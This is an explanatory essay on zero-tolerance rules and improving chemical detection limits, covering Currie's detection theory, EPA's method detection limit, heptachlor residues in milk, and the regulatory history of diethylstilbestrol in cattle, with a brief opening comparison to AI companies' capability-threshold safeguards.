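# Zero-tolerance standards and improving detection methods

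## What "not detectable" means, and why it changes

Under a zero-tolerance standard, any confirmed presence of a forbidden thing is a violation. Governments and sports bodies apply such rules to pesticides on crops, drugs in meat, doping agents in athletes' urine and cannabis in drivers' blood. The US pesticide regulations, as published by FindLaw, say that under a zero tolerance "no amount" of the chemical may remain on a raw crop offered for shipment. In practice, the limit is the smallest amount a laboratory can detect, because inspectors can only act on what a laboratory finds. Between the 1940s and the 1980s, chemists lowered that amount roughly a billionfold, so rules whose wording stayed the same came to forbid far smaller traces. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar problem, because several have promised extra safeguards once a model reaches a set level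 of dangerous ability, and the ability they measure depends on how well they test.

### Why no test can show absence

In 1979 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew approval for diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that made cattle and sheep grow faster and that causes cancer in animals. The more sensitive half of the official test for DES in meat could detect it down to 2 parts per billion (ppb), or two grams in a thousand tonnes. Even at that concentration, 100 grams of liver would contain 450 trillion molecules of DES, according to FDA's *Diethylstilbestrol; Withdrawal of Approval of New Animal Drug Applications; Commissioner's Decision* (1979).

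Two ppb of 100 grams is 0.2 micrograms. A mole of DES weighs about 268 grams and contains 6.02 × 10²³ molecules, so 0.2 micrograms of DES contains about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ molecules.

A piece of liver with slightly less DES than this would pass the test. A better instrument reduces the number of molecules that can go undetected, but never to zero. A method a million times more sensitive, working at 2 parts per quadrillion, would still pass a piece of liver with just under 450 million molecules of DES. The Cato Institute's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* argues that Congress wrote its ban on carcinogenic residues as if a chemist could be sure that nothing was there. No chemist can be sure of that, because a negative result shows only that the amount is below a limit that depends on the test.

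### Telling a small signal from noise

The value of x depends on the scatter in an instrument's readings. If an analyst runs a blank (a sample known to contain none of the substance) through the instrument many times, the readings will not all be zero. Their standard deviation, σ, describes how widely they scatter. A faint reading from a real sample might be the substance or might be more of the same scatter.

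Lloyd Currie, a chemist at the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), sorted this out in a seven-page paper in 1968. He separated three levels that chemists had been running together, which NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination* sets out with his multipliers:

| Level | Meaning | Blank well known | Blank measured alongside the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical level | The reading above which the analyst declares the substance present | 1.64σ | 2.33σ |
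| Detection limit | The true amount that will reliably produce a reading above the critical level | 3.29σ | 4.65σ |
| Quantitation limit | The true amount that the analyst can measure to within a stated error, here 10% | 10σ | 14.1σ |

The multipliers follow from the risks that Currie chose to accept. With ordinary bell-shaped scatter, 5% of blank readings land more than 1.64σ above the blank's average, so an analyst who draws the line there will wrongly report a detection in one clean sample in twenty. If a sample's true content is exactly on that line, its readings scatter evenly to both sides and the analyst misses it half the time. To reduce the misses to 5% as well, the true content has to be another 1.64σ higher, which gives 3.29σ. At 10σ the scatter is a tenth of the amount, hence the 10% error. The last column is larger by a factor of √2 because the analyst is subtracting one uncertain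 reading from another.

With a σ of 0.1 ppb, the analyst reports a detection from about 0.16 ppb, can reliably detect the substance from about 0.33 ppb, and can measure the amount reasonably well from 1 ppb. Between 0.33 and 1 ppb, the laboratory can tell that the substance is present but cannot measure the amount well. A ban on any detectable amount applies in that range, where a numerical limit is hard to enforce.

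Currie applied eight published definitions of "detection limit" to the same simple radioactivity measurement and got answers that differed by a factor of nearly 1,000, which showed the need for a common definition. According to *Limits of Detection and Quantification in Analytical Chemistry* (2019), his scheme has since become the internationally accepted basis for both limits. The terminology, however, remained inconsistent. The US Environmental Protection Agency's proposed *Guidelines Establishing Test Procedures for the Analysis of Pollutants* (2003) estimated that published methods had used more than 50 terms for these ideas, with different organisations often meaning different things by the same term.

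### EPA's method detection limit, with numbers

EPA has its own procedure for determining a detection limit, which its staff published in 1981 and the agency adopted for water pollution work in 1984. The current version is *Definition and Procedure for the Determination of the Method Detection Limit* (2016). A laboratory adds a small known amount of the pollutant to at least seven samples of clean water, takes them through every step of the analytical method on at least three separate days, and calculates the standard deviation of the results. For seven samples, it multiplies the standard deviation by 3.143.

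In an invented example, seven samples, each with 1.0 nanogram per litre added, give readings of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Their standard deviation is 0.129, and multiplying it by 3.143 gives a method detection limit of 0.41 nanograms per litre. In the 2003 proposal, EPA multiplied the standard deviation by 10 to get its quantitation level, which would be about 1.3 nanograms per litre here.

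The multiplier of 3.143 corrects for the small number of readings. Seven readings give only a rough estimate of the scatter, so reaching 99% confidence requires a wide margin; with a hundred readings, the multiplier drops to 2.365. Even with this correction, EPA considers a limit between half and double the earlier figure normal for a seven-sample calculation.

Since 2016 the laboratory must also run at least seven blanks. If they all give numerical readings, it adds 3.143 times their standard deviation to their average, and uses the higher of the two limits. If the blanks in the example average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.12, the result is 0.48, which replaces 0.41. EPA's *Method Detection Limit*, a page of answers to laboratories' questions, explains that the procedure changed because, as detectors improve, contamination from the laboratory's own air, supplies and equipment can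 matter more than the instrument's sensitivity.

Despite its name, EPA's method detection limit corresponds to Currie's critical level. It limits the chance of reporting a clean sample as contaminated but not the chance of missing real contamination, so a sample whose true content equals the limit will go undetected about half the time.

A detection limit also depends on the laboratory as much as on the chemistry. When EPA drafted a new test for mercury in water, one contract laboratory achieved a limit of 0.05 nanograms per litre. Studies elsewhere suggested that 0.2 was more realistic for laboratories generally, and EPA published that figure. All twelve laboratories in a later trial achieved lower limits. Carmakers, chemical manufacturers and electric utilities still sued over the method and over how EPA calculated detection limits in general. The calculation, which uses standard deviations,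 matters legally because these limits help to decide who is breaking the law. EPA settled in 2000 and agreed to reassess its procedures.

### Clean samples that fail

A 99% confidence level means that about one clean sample in a hundred will read above the limit. That risk is modest for a single test, but laboratories rarely test for only one substance. According to The Analytical Scientist's *Gurus of Pesticide Residue Analysis*, methods in the 1960s covered 5 to 20 pesticides, and the gas chromatography methods of the 1970s eventually covered 200.

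If each test has an independent 1% chance of a false positive, the chance that a clean sample fails at least one of *n* tests is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 5% for 5 pesticides, 18% for 20, and 87% for 200. A laboratory that screened 1,000 clean samples for 200 pesticides would run 200,000 tests and should expect around 2,000 false positives. The real rate may be higher than 1%, because EPA lets a laboratory keep an existing detection limit if fewer than 3% of its blanks exceed it and the recalculated limit is within a factor of two of it. At 3%, a clean sample tested for 20 substances would fail at least one test 46% of the time.

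The standard remedy is to confirm each positive with a second test. If that test has the same 1% error rate and its errors are independent of the first test's, it would cut the 2,000 false positives to about 20. But a contaminated bottle will cause a false positive on both tests, and a chemical similar to the target may do the same. In the early 1960s, chemists looking for chlorinated pesticides kept seeing up to 14 unexplained peaks in their results and suspected breakdown products of the pesticides. According to LCGC Europe, a chromatography journal, a researcher named Jensen found the same peaks in archived bird feathers from before 1945, too early for the pesticides to be the source. The peaks came from polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a group of industrial chemicals that probably made many early pesticide readings too high.

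A numerical limit well above the detection limit avoids most of this trouble. If the law allows 10 ppb and the laboratory can detect 0.3 ppb, a spurious reading of 0.4 ppb has no legal consequence. Under zero tolerance the same reading is a suspected violation, because the rule puts the legal boundary where measurements are least reliable.

### From parts per million to parts per quadrillion

In the 1940s chemists measured the insecticide DDT by turning it into a coloured compound and reading how much light it absorbed. According to LCGC Europe, this method could detect DDT down to about 10 parts per million (ppm). Gas chromatography, which separates a mixture by carrying it as vapour through a long coated tube, became practical in 1952. The electron capture detector, which responds strongly to molecules that contain chlorine or fluorine, followed in 1960. According to LCGC Europe, it made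 measurement in the parts per billion (ppb) range possible and helped show that chlorinated pesticides had spread practically everywhere.

TCDD, the most toxic dioxin, was an impurity in Agent Orange, the herbicide that US forces sprayed over Vietnam. Two Harvard scientists wanted to detect it in Vietnamese samples at 1 part per trillion (ppt), but the lowest detection limit anyone had reported for TCDD in animal tissue was 50 ppb, which is 50,000 times higher. *An Improved Analysis* (Baughman and Meselson, 1973) describes the method they built instead.

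They used a high-resolution mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts molecules by weight finely enough to tell TCDD, at 319.9 mass units, from most other organic residues, at 320.1 or 320.2. A broad scan of the region could detect about 100 picograms (trillionths of a gram). Narrowing the scan, so that the detector spent more time on the right masses, lowered this to 20. Then they had a computer add up many scans. Random noise partly cancels as scans accumulate, while the real signal grows, so sixty scans improve the ratio of signal to noise by a factor of about √60, or nearly eight. This lowered the limit to around 1 picogram. Reducing the scatter, which is Currie's σ, lowers every limit in the table above.

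The full procedure, from raw sample to result, was less sensitive than the instrument alone. Baughman and Meselson could detect TCDD in human milk to which they had added 0.1 ppb, but interference from a PCB kept them from reaching a detection limit of 1 ppt.

Blood serum holds far less fat than body tissue, and therefore far less dioxin, so testing it for dioxins requires sensitivity in parts per quadrillion, according to The Analytical Scientist. The food and drug lawyer Hutt (1985) wrote in *The Importance of Analytical Chemistry to Food and Drug Regulation* that methods already existed at that level "and perhaps lower".

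### Present, detectable, harmful

Under a hypothetical 1970 law forbidding any detectable TCDD in food, a food that has always contained 1 ppb would be legal if the test could detect only 50 ppb or more. It would become illegal once a test could detect 0.1 ppb, even though neither the law nor the recipe had changed. The chemist Jaap Hanekamp, a critic of zero tolerance, writes in *Regulating the Low-Level Presence of Chemicals in Foods* (Food Safety, 2014) that for a substance without a permitted level, "nonpresence" keeps moving to lower concentrations as instruments improve. How fast it moves depends on whether the law names one approved method or accepts the best method available at the time of the decision.

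The amount of a substance that is present, the amount a laboratory can detect, and the amount that does harm are three different quantities. Any one of them can change, or turn out to be different from what people thought, while the others stay the same. The PCBs in the feathers Jensen studied had been there for decades before anyone identified them, so their sudden appearance in the scientific literature did not show whether contamination was rising.

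The detection limit also has no natural relation to the harmful dose. Critics of zero tolerance, including Hanekamp, usually have in mind traces that are detectable but harmless, whereas TCDD could kill at levels too low to detect. A single oral dose of 0.6 micrograms per kilogram kills a male guinea pig, which is less than 1 ppb of the animal's body weight even if none of it is excreted. Baughman and Meselson pointed out that with a detection limit of 50 ppb, a guinea pig could die of TCDD and no chemist could prove it. They based their target of 1 ppt for a better test on the lethal level, dividing it by 100 for non-lethal effects and by another 10 for safety, whereas a rule against detectable residues bases its limit on what the available test can detect.

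Carcinogens are the hard case because there may be no harmless dose. A cancer expert told the FDA hearing on DES that no data supported the conclusion that any amount above a single molecule would be without effect. If he was right, every improvement in detection reveals a real risk, though the decision from that hearing also accepts that the risk should shrink with the number of molecules. But if there is a safe dose, detecting amounts below it reveals no risk.

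### Is better detection something to fear?

By the early 1980s, many people thought the law had not kept up with detection methods. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, interviewed 50 researchers, former FDA officials, and representatives of industry and consumers about the Delaney Clause, the American ban on approving food additives that cause cancer. Most wanted the clause changed. They thought absolute safety was an unrealistic goal, largely because scientists could now detect substances at parts per billion or trillion.

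Hutt took the opposite view of the instruments. His article, which began as an address to the Association of Official Analytical Chemists on its hundredth anniversary, argues that the history of food and drug regulation is much more a history of chemistry than of law. Roman law already prohibited adulterated food, and an English statute of 1266 prohibited food that was "not wholesome for Man's Body", but offenders were hard to catch until methods of detection improved. Medieval spice inspectors had only their eyes, noses and tongues, and in 1592 the grocers of London petitioned about the inspectors' poor work. In the 1850s Arthur Hassall used a microscope to find adulteration that no other method could reveal, and Parliament passed three new statutes between 1860 and 1875. Hutt concludes that progress in analysis "led, and indeed forced" progress in consumer protection, and that the country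 should have "no fear" of finding more contaminants at lower levels.

This is persuasive as history, if a little generous to the audience. But most of his examples concern fraud and gross adulteration, where detecting the substance nearly proves the wrongdoing. Juniper berries in pepper, for example, are fraud at any concentration high enough to profit a merchant. Detecting parts per quadrillion of a contaminant that nobody added on purpose doesn't establish wrongdoing in the same way.

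Hutt writes that the public was not pleased to learn that the food supply contains unavoidable filth and low levels of known carcinogens, but learned to cope. It coped because FDA set acceptable levels for both. His confidence in ever better detection therefore depends on regulators being free to respond to a new finding by setting a limit above zero, which a zero-tolerance statute, read literally, does not allow.

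## Pesticides registered as leaving "no residue"

In the 1950s, a company that wanted to sell a pesticide for American food crops dealt with two agencies. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) registered the product under a 1947 act, and FDA set a tolerance, the largest residue a crop could lawfully carry, under the Pesticide Residues Amendment of 1954. Congress wanted FDA to weigh consumers' safety against the need for an adequate food supply when it set tolerances for raw crops, according to the National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987). Zero tolerances came from how the two agencies handled residues that nobody could find or that nobody had studied properly, not from an instruction by Congress to aim for zero.

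USDA could register a pesticide on a "no residue" basis, with no tolerance required, if the company showed that the product left nothing on the crop when farmers followed the label. A zero tolerance, by contrast, was a formal decision by FDA, which might consider the chemical too dangerous to allow in food or might lack data. The National Academy of Sciences' *Use of Pesticides in Food Production* (1956) explained that FDA could reject an application or set the tolerance at zero if it found the evidence on toxicity or residues inadequate.

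At a May 1964 hearing, printed as the House Committee on Agriculture's *Administration of Pesticide Laws and Regulations* (1964), senior USDA official M. R. Clarkson listed what a company had to supply. USDA required proof that the product killed the pest under a variety of conditions. It also required studies in which laboratory animals ate varying amounts of the product and their blood, tissues and organs were examined under a microscope. For a product used on food, the company also had to supply "detailed chemical analyses of residues, if any".

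Before FDA would grant a tolerance, the company also had to provide an analytical method that inspectors could use to enforce it, according to the residue chemist Gunter Zweig. His 1970 essay on the "vanishing zero" was reprinted in the United Nations handbook *Industrial Production and Formulation of Pesticides in Developing Countries* (UNIDO, 1972). A company seeking a no-residue registration had little reason to use a more sensitive test for its product than USDA required.

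### Heptachlor in hay and milk

Heptachlor is a chlorinated insecticide related to DDT. To kill weevils, farmers in the western United States sprayed 4 ounces an acre on alfalfa in early spring, before the new growth passed two inches. Dairy cows eat alfalfa hay, and the FDA allowed no pesticide in milk.

The early evidence was reassuring. In *Excretion of Heptachlor Epoxide in the Milk of Dairy Cows*, Ely, Moore and colleagues (1955) fed cows hay from forage treated with 3.8 to 8 ounces of heptachlor an acre a week before cutting. They detected neither heptachlor nor heptachlor epoxide, which cows' bodies make from heptachlor, in the milk. But the epoxide appeared when they fed a cow 1.3 milligrams of heptachlor per kilogram of body weight. According to FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, other researchers had already given cows 3 milligrams per kilogram a day for two weeks, found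 up to 1.8 ppm of epoxide in the milk, and could still detect residues 51 days after the feeding stopped. Chemists therefore knew that heptachlor could pass from feed to milk, but they had not detected this in cows fed sprayed hay.

FDA tested the national milk supply in 1958, mainly with paper chromatography, which separates a mixture by letting it creep up a sheet of paper. Clifford, Bassen and Mills reported in *Chlorinated Organic Pesticide Residues in Fluid Milk* that 23 of 936 samples contained 0.1 ppm or more of a chlorinated pesticide, the level they called "substantial". FDA's central laboratory rechecked 168 samples more closely and found significant amounts in 5, traces in 127 and nothing in 36. A zero tolerance, taken literally, would have condemned nearly four-fifths of that milk. But when the district laboratories retested 17 of their "substantial" samples with more exact methods,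 four turned out to contain no residue.

The central laboratory also exposed houseflies to extracts of the 168 samples. Extracts from 33% or 54% of the samples poisoned the flies, depending on how the chemists purified them. Clifford and colleagues explained that flies are extremely sensitive to heptachlor and its epoxide, among other pesticides, and that a few hundredths of a part per million might not show on the paper. But the fly test could not identify the poison, because flies respond to everything toxic in the extract.

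Gas chromatography with the electron capture detector could both find and identify such traces. Zweig wrote that the older colour test for DDT could detect about 2 micrograms and the new detector 1 picogram, which is two million times less. The colour test took seven hours for four milk samples, while a gas chromatograph could do a complete analysis for the related insecticide aldrin in under ten minutes. He also pointed out that the colour tests did not always detect what a pesticide had turned into, such as the epoxide formed from heptachlor, so the chemical seemed to have disappeared.

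A very small amount of heptachlor on hay is enough to leave a trace in milk. Demott, Miles and colleagues (1966), in *Secretion of Heptachlor Epoxide in Milk*, fed twelve cows hay containing 0.08 or 0.29 ppm of heptachlor and its epoxide for 35 days. On average, 17% and 9% of the intake, respectively, passed into the milk, all of it as epoxide. A cow that ate 15 kilograms a day of the cleaner hay and gave 20 kilograms of milk would take in 1.2 milligrams and pass on about 0.2, leaving 0.01 ppm in the milk. That is above zero, though only a tenth of the level FDA's chemists had called substantial in 1958.

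USDA accepted a label for the alfalfa treatment in the western states based on "extensive data" showing no residue of heptachlor in the hay, according to the newspaper report *Heptachlor now cleared for use on alfalfa*. Under the label, farmers had to wait 30 days before harvesting or grazing. But USDA withdrew its approval of the standard treatment in Utah, which used the same 4 ounces at the same stage of growth, because some samples had small residues.

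### "A new machine"

W. R. Poage, the Texas congressman chairing the 1964 hearing, opened it with a complaint about the treatment of dairy farmers in Maryland and Virginia. He said they had bought their winter alfalfa the previous autumn, all of it with the same pesticide treatment, and nobody had objected to their milk in December, January or February. Then officials told them the whole crop was unusable because, as Poage understood it, "somebody had invented a new machine" that could detect much smaller quantities of the poison. He wanted to know how the alfalfa had become poisonous at a later date. He didn't name the pesticide in his opening remarks, but it was probably heptachlor, a standard treatment for alfalfa weevil.

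The alfalfa had been the same all winter, so the residue was no more dangerous in March than in December. The new machine could not show whether it was harmful, but if it was, families had been drinking it since December.

The Economic Opportunity Act, passed in August 1964, let USDA pay dairy farmers fair market value for milk that officials had ordered off the market since 1 January of that year. *USDA Announces Milk Indemnity Program* (1964) told Pennsylvania farmers that the payments were for residues of chemicals that the federal government had "registered and approved" at the time of use. Congress renewed this temporary authority four times, according to the list of acts on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal law. It then passed a lasting version, which was still in the U.S. Code as *Indemnity payments to dairy farmers and manufacturers of dairy products* (2002). The program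 moved the cost of better detection from farmers, who had followed the label, to taxpayers, but it did not change the rule that created the cost.

### The Academy's committee of 1965

Clarkson told the hearing that progress in measuring tiny residues was "constantly upsetting the determination" of whether a residue existed. The Secretaries of Agriculture and of Health, Education, and Welfare had therefore asked the National Academy of Sciences to have experts examine "zero tolerance" and "no residue".

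In June 1965, the Academy's Pesticide Residues Committee recommended dropping the concepts of "no residue" and "zero tolerance" because it found them scientifically and administratively untenable. Chemists could not demonstrate that a residue was zero, so a more sensitive test could undermine a registration that rested on finding none. The committee wanted the agencies to start from toxicology instead, estimating how much of a chemical a person could safely consume each day and what share of that amount a proposed use would add to the diet. The agencies could then register the use as leaving either a "negligible" residue or a larger "permissible" one, with a numerical limit in both cases.

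The agencies needed no new law for this, because the 1954 amendment already let FDA set tolerances above zero. On 13 April 1966 they published in the Federal Register their plan for carrying out the report, and they began to phase out no-residue registrations. A manufacturer whose product left a small residue now had to obtain a finite tolerance. The pesticide regulations came to define a negligible residue as one that would ordinarily add to the diet less than 1/2,000 of the amount that had no effect on the most sensitive animal species tested.

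Suppose the most sensitive animal shows no effect at 2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. One two-thousandth of that is 0.001 milligrams per kilogram, or 0.06 milligrams a day for a person who weighs 60 kilograms. If that person eats 300 grams of the crop each day, a residue below 0.2 ppm counts as negligible. A crop with 0.05 ppm is legal whether the laboratory can detect 0.1 ppm or 0.0001 ppm. The test must still be able to detect a violation, but improving it further no longer changes what the farmer may do.

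A limit above zero could still be strict. International experts recommended a temporary limit of 0.005 ppm for heptachlor and its epoxide in whole milk until the end of 1970, according to INCHEM, a database of chemical safety documents. Milk from the cow in the earlier calculation, at 0.01 ppm, would have exceeded that limit.

By then many chemists had lost patience with zero tolerances. Zweig wrote that some of his colleagues divided history into B.C. and A.C., before and after cranberries. Just before Thanksgiving in 1959, FDA had seized cranberries containing traces of the weedkiller aminotriazole, for which it allowed no residue. Two months later, health authorities in Hawaii seized about 920 pounds of butter contaminated with insecticides. When Zweig gave dairy cattle feed containing 0.5 ppm of DDT, the colour test found none in their milk. Chemists using better methods then found pesticides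 at less than 0.1 ppm in many samples of ordinary milk and butter. Zweig concluded that a zero tolerance for milk was impractical.

### What survives in American law

The 1966 reform kept the zero standard for a pesticide that has no tolerance on a particular food, so a residue at any level can be a violation, according to CAST (2024), an American council of agricultural scientists. Congress left this in place in 1996 when, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* describes, it brought raw and processed food under a single safety standard for pesticide residues. A tolerance may be missing because of a known danger, or only because no company ever applied for one. Perhaps farmers grow the crop abroad, and the manufacturer never expected to sell the pesticide for it in the United States.

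FDA takes the same position on contaminants generally. For some, it publishes an action level, a concentration at or above which it will take legal action to remove a product from the market. Where neither a tolerance nor an action level exists, FDA's guidance allows but doesn't require it to act at the minimal detectable level, which falls whenever methods improve. The agency has long used some of this discretion. A witness at a U.S. House hearing around 1970 said that food without a tolerance was subject to seizure when residues exceeded "established working levels". But growers can't rely on officials' restraint as they can on a published limit.

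The scientific case against this kind of zero standard is based on dose. CAST cites an FDA study of the American diet from 2004–2005, which detected residues of 77 pesticides. FDA scientists compared people's exposure to each one with its chronic reference dose, the daily amount considered safe over a lifetime. Exposure exceeded 1% of that dose for only three pesticides. It was between 0.1% and 1% for another fourteen, and below 0.1% for the remaining 60. These figures are strong evidence that a detectable residue is usually harmless, but weaker evidence about any particular chemical, because the reliability of a reference dose depends on the studies used to set it.

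Heptachlor is a difficult case for critics of zero tolerances. It persists in the environment and becomes more concentrated as it moves up the food chain. By the mid-1970s, chemists had found residues of heptachlor and its relative chlordane in human tissue, human milk and fetuses, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1976). EPA suspended most uses at the end of 1975 because of evidence that it causes cancer in animals. A regulator who had set a tolerance that seemed safe by the toxicology of 1955 would have allowed two decades of accumulation that nobody could then reverse. In March 1986, more than ten years after the suspension, FDA and the Arkansas health department found illegal heptachlor residues in milk from local farms, and the contamination proved widespread, EXTOXNET (1986) reported.

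This is a stronger argument for banning the use of such a chemical than for setting a limit at the lowest detectable level. Heptachlor's no-residue registration did not keep it out of milk. Consumers had the least protection in the years when chemists knew least, because farmers could keep spraying until tests were sensitive enough to detect the residue.

A zero tolerance works better as a way of catching misuse. During the 1958 milk survey, inspectors from FDA's Kansas City district traced DDT in the milk of two farms (0.3 ppm at one and 0.03 ppm at the other) to an exterminator who had sprayed their barns. He admitted knowing that DDT was prohibited around dairy barns, and said he used it because it was cheaper. If the approved use of a chemical leaves no residue, even a small confirmed residue is a good reason to investigate. The same reasoning fails for the alfalfa farmers, who had followed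 the label.

### The European default of 0.01 mg/kg

Under Regulation 396/2005, the European Union applies a default maximum of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram (0.01 ppm) to any pesticide that has no specific limit for a food. A shipment of fruit with 0.004 ppm of such a pesticide is therefore legal in the EU, but it could be a violation in the United States once a laboratory confirmed the residue. The EU similarly sets a "technical zero" for traces of unapproved genetically modified crops in animal feed, and treats anything below that level as absent.

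The default is low, but ordinary laboratories can measure it. Zweig calculated around 1970 that an instrument able to detect 1 nanogram could detect 0.01 ppm in a crop, and he thought this good enough in most cases to prove a pesticide absent. For example, a chemist might extract the residue from 100 grams of crop into 10 millilitres of solvent and inject 0.01 millilitres. One nanogram in the injection then means one microgram in the whole extract, or 0.01 ppm in the crop.

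The EU also sets many specific limits at the quantitation limit and marks them with an asterisk in its tables. These can be higher than 0.01 mg/kg for foods that are hard to analyse, such as tea and spices. They also depend partly on the available instruments, because the European Commission can lower them when the EU's reference laboratories report that they can measure smaller amounts. Unlike the American standard, however, these limits don't tighten until the Commission amends them, and traders can read the amendment before they ship.

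Regulators can set a residue limit at the quantitation limit for reasons other than food safety. In 2023 the EU adopted Regulation 2023/334, which lowers the limits for the insecticides clothianidin and thiamethoxam to the quantitation limit from 7 March 2026. The EU had already banned outdoor use of both because they harm bees, and it justified the lower limits by citing the danger to pollinators worldwide, including in the countries that grow its imports. For exporters, the effect is close to a ban on using either insecticide on crops bound for the EU, and a study showing that the residue is harmless to eat would not address the EU's objection.

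## Diethylstilbestrol in cattle and sheep, 1954 to 1980

Steers given diethylstilbestrol (DES) gained weight faster on less feed. FDA approved the hormone as a feed additive in 1954, and by 1959 growers could use it in cattle and sheep, in feed or as implants. Each implant was a 15-milligram pellet, and growers usually put two in an animal's ear about 120 days before slaughter, according to *Hess & Clark, Division of Rhodia, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (1974), the main court ruling on the drug, as reprinted in Environmental Law Reporter. In 1975 American slaughterhouses handled more than 25 million DES-treated cattle and over 7 million sheep.

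The companies won their first approvals with a mouse test that detected no residue in the meat 48 hours after an animal's last dose. That result was no longer enough after Congress passed the Delaney Clause in 1958. Because DES causes cancer in animals, the clause would ordinarily have kept it off the market, however little of it people ate.

### The exception of 1962

Members of Congress first proposed an exception for DES in 1960 and enacted it two years later. Under this "DES proviso", FDA may approve a carcinogenic drug for food animals if the drug does not harm the animals and if "no residue of such drug will be found" in their meat, milk or eggs. Testing must use methods that the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare has prescribed or approved by regulation. The Secretary must also be reasonably certain that farmers will follow the label. A drug can therefore be legal even if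 it leaves residue in meat that the approved test does not detect.

Arthur Flemming, the Secretary in 1960, assured Congress there would be no "never-ending search" for more delicate tests. But he wrote to the committee considering the exception that industry would still have to develop "adequate analytical methods" and supply them to the government. He did not explain who would bear the cost if a method that was adequate in 1960 looked crude ten years later.

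Representative Leonor Sullivan of Missouri pointed to chickens treated with hormones and warned that new tests would find residues that the old ones had missed. Supporters of the proviso maintained that consumers would lose nothing. Representative Oren Harris told the House that the Secretary would have to make "a positive finding" that no residue would be found, and Senator Hubert Humphrey said the proviso preserved the Delaney Clause's protection "in its full vigor".

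### Four tests for the same drug

In 1963 the FDA approved a two-test method for detecting DES. In the first test, the mouse uterine assay, analysts fed liver from treated animals to immature mice and weighed the mice's uteruses, which grow in response to estrogens (the hormones that DES imitates). The assay could detect 2 ppb, but it responded to any estrogen. The second test, paper chromatography, was supposed to distinguish DES from other estrogens, but only at 10 ppb or more.

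USDA, which inspected the meat, judged the FDA-approved method impractical and did not use it for monitoring. The method needed large numbers of mice in carefully controlled cages and took more than two weeks, by which time the rest of the animal had normally gone to market.

In 1971 USDA began testing livers with gas-liquid chromatography, which could detect 0.5 ppb, and found residues. FDA responded that December by requiring growers to stop feeding DES seven days before slaughter instead of two. In 1972 USDA still found residues in 36 of 2,003 cattle livers, or 1.8%.

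The most sensitive test used radioactivity. USDA scientists made DES in which radioactive carbon-14 replaced some of the ordinary carbon, gave it to cattle, and later measured the radiation from each tissue. This method can show where the drug goes in an animal's body and how long it stays there, but it cannot check meat from a shop because it detects only DES that was labelled in advance.

| Test | Smallest amount of DES | Main limitation |
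|---|---|---|
| Mouse uterine assay | 2 ppb | Responds to any estrogen |
| Paper chromatography | 10 ppb | Five times less sensitive than the mouse assay |
| Gas-liquid chromatography | 0.5 ppb | Cannot identify DES with certainty |
| Radioactive tracers | Below 0.1 ppb in cattle liver | Works only in animals given labelled DES |

In the first feeding study, steers ate 20 milligrams of ordinary DES a day for two weeks and then a single radioactive dose of 10 milligrams. Seven days later, the livers of two steers held the equivalent of 0.13 and 0.37 ppb of DES. After ten days, the livers of two others held 0.08 ppb each. The researchers calculated these figures as if all the radioactivity were still DES, although the body converts part of the drug into other substances. They analysed one of the seven-day livers further and confirmed 22% of its radioactivity as DES.

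In the first implant study, four steers each received 28 milligrams of labelled DES, slightly less than the usual two pellets. The researchers killed one steer every 30 days and found radioactivity in every tissue they examined, except the visceral fat of the steer killed at 90 days. The livers contained 0.07 to 0.13 ppb of identified DES. In the steer killed at 120 days, part of a pellet was undissolved, so the animal was presumably still absorbing the drug when it died.

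A second implant study found radioactivity at 120 days in liver, kidney and tongue, among other tissues, but not in shoulder, rib muscle or brisket. Most people eat far more of those cuts than of liver. FDA nevertheless assumed that the cuts contained residues too small for the study to detect, partly because the first study had found radioactivity in muscle.

Whether researchers found DES residues depended on the test they used. In another experiment, researchers gave 64 steers two 30-milligram implants each, twice the usual dose, and tested their tissues by gas chromatography. They found no DES in animals killed more than 28 days after implantation, according to the Federal Register (1979), the government journal where FDA published its final decision on the drug. That test could not detect residues below 0.5 ppb, and the mouse assay could not detect them below 2 ppb, so both would miss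 a residue of 0.1 ppb at 120 days.

FDA later explained that it had never expected the meat to be free of DES, because traces of any drug remain in an animal indefinitely, in ever smaller amounts. The agency chose a seven-day waiting period because nearly all residues would by then have dropped below 2 ppb, a level it once considered safe. The waiting period, like the approval itself, therefore depended on how little DES the mouse uterus test could detect.

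### Two withdrawals and a court ruling

On 4 August 1972 FDA withdrew approval of DES in feed without a hearing. It cited USDA's new findings and noted that chemists were developing even more sensitive tests. FDA concluded that the law left "no alternative", even though it knew of no public health hazard from the drug. It let companies sell their stocks until December.

Implants stayed on the market at first, because they put about one-thirtieth as much DES into an animal and USDA had not found residues from them. When the tracer results arrived, FDA withdrew approval of implants too, on 27 April 1973, again without a hearing. FDA explained in its order that neither the mouse assay nor gas chromatography was sensitive enough to establish that no residue remained at 120 days. It also stated that the Commissioner had "no reason to believe" that implants had presented a public health hazard,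 and it allowed farmers to sell cattle that already carried them.

The manufacturers sued. In *Hess & Clark v. FDA* (January 1974), the federal appeals court in Washington set aside FDA's withdrawal of approval for implants, mainly because FDA had published the tracer results and ruled on them on the same day, giving the companies no chance to respond. A companion ruling helped restore the approvals for feed.

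The court also considered whether FDA could have won on the merits. According to Environmental Law Reporter, the judges found the Delaney Clause "plainly inapplicable" to residues found by an unapproved method. The approved method was the mouse assay, and nobody had found a residue with it. Peter Hutt, who later told analytical chemists not to fear finding more contaminants, had taken the same position before Congress in 1972, when he was FDA's chief counsel. By the time the case reached court, FDA's lawyers had stopped relying on the clause.

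Better tests could still help FDA withdraw a drug under the law's separate general safety clause, which applies when new evidence, expressly including "tests by new methods", means that the drug is no longer shown to be safe. But the court required FDA to produce some evidence connecting the residue with harm before the companies had to prove their product safe. FDA's statement that it saw no health hazard weakened its position. The judges also expected the agency to weigh the drug's benefits, and they suggested that it might ban the sale of liver instead of the implants.

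Under this ruling, findings from a more sensitive instrument could be used as evidence of danger but could not trigger the automatic ban. The companies had the protection Flemming had seemed to promise, at least while the 1963 method remained in the regulations.

### Revoking the mouse test

Two months after losing in court, FDA proposed to delete the approved detection method from its regulations. It then held the hearing it had tried to avoid. In 1978 the administrative law judge concluded that the general safety clause required FDA to withdraw its approval of DES. He did not apply the Delaney Clause, because an approved detection method still existed and had found no DES residues.

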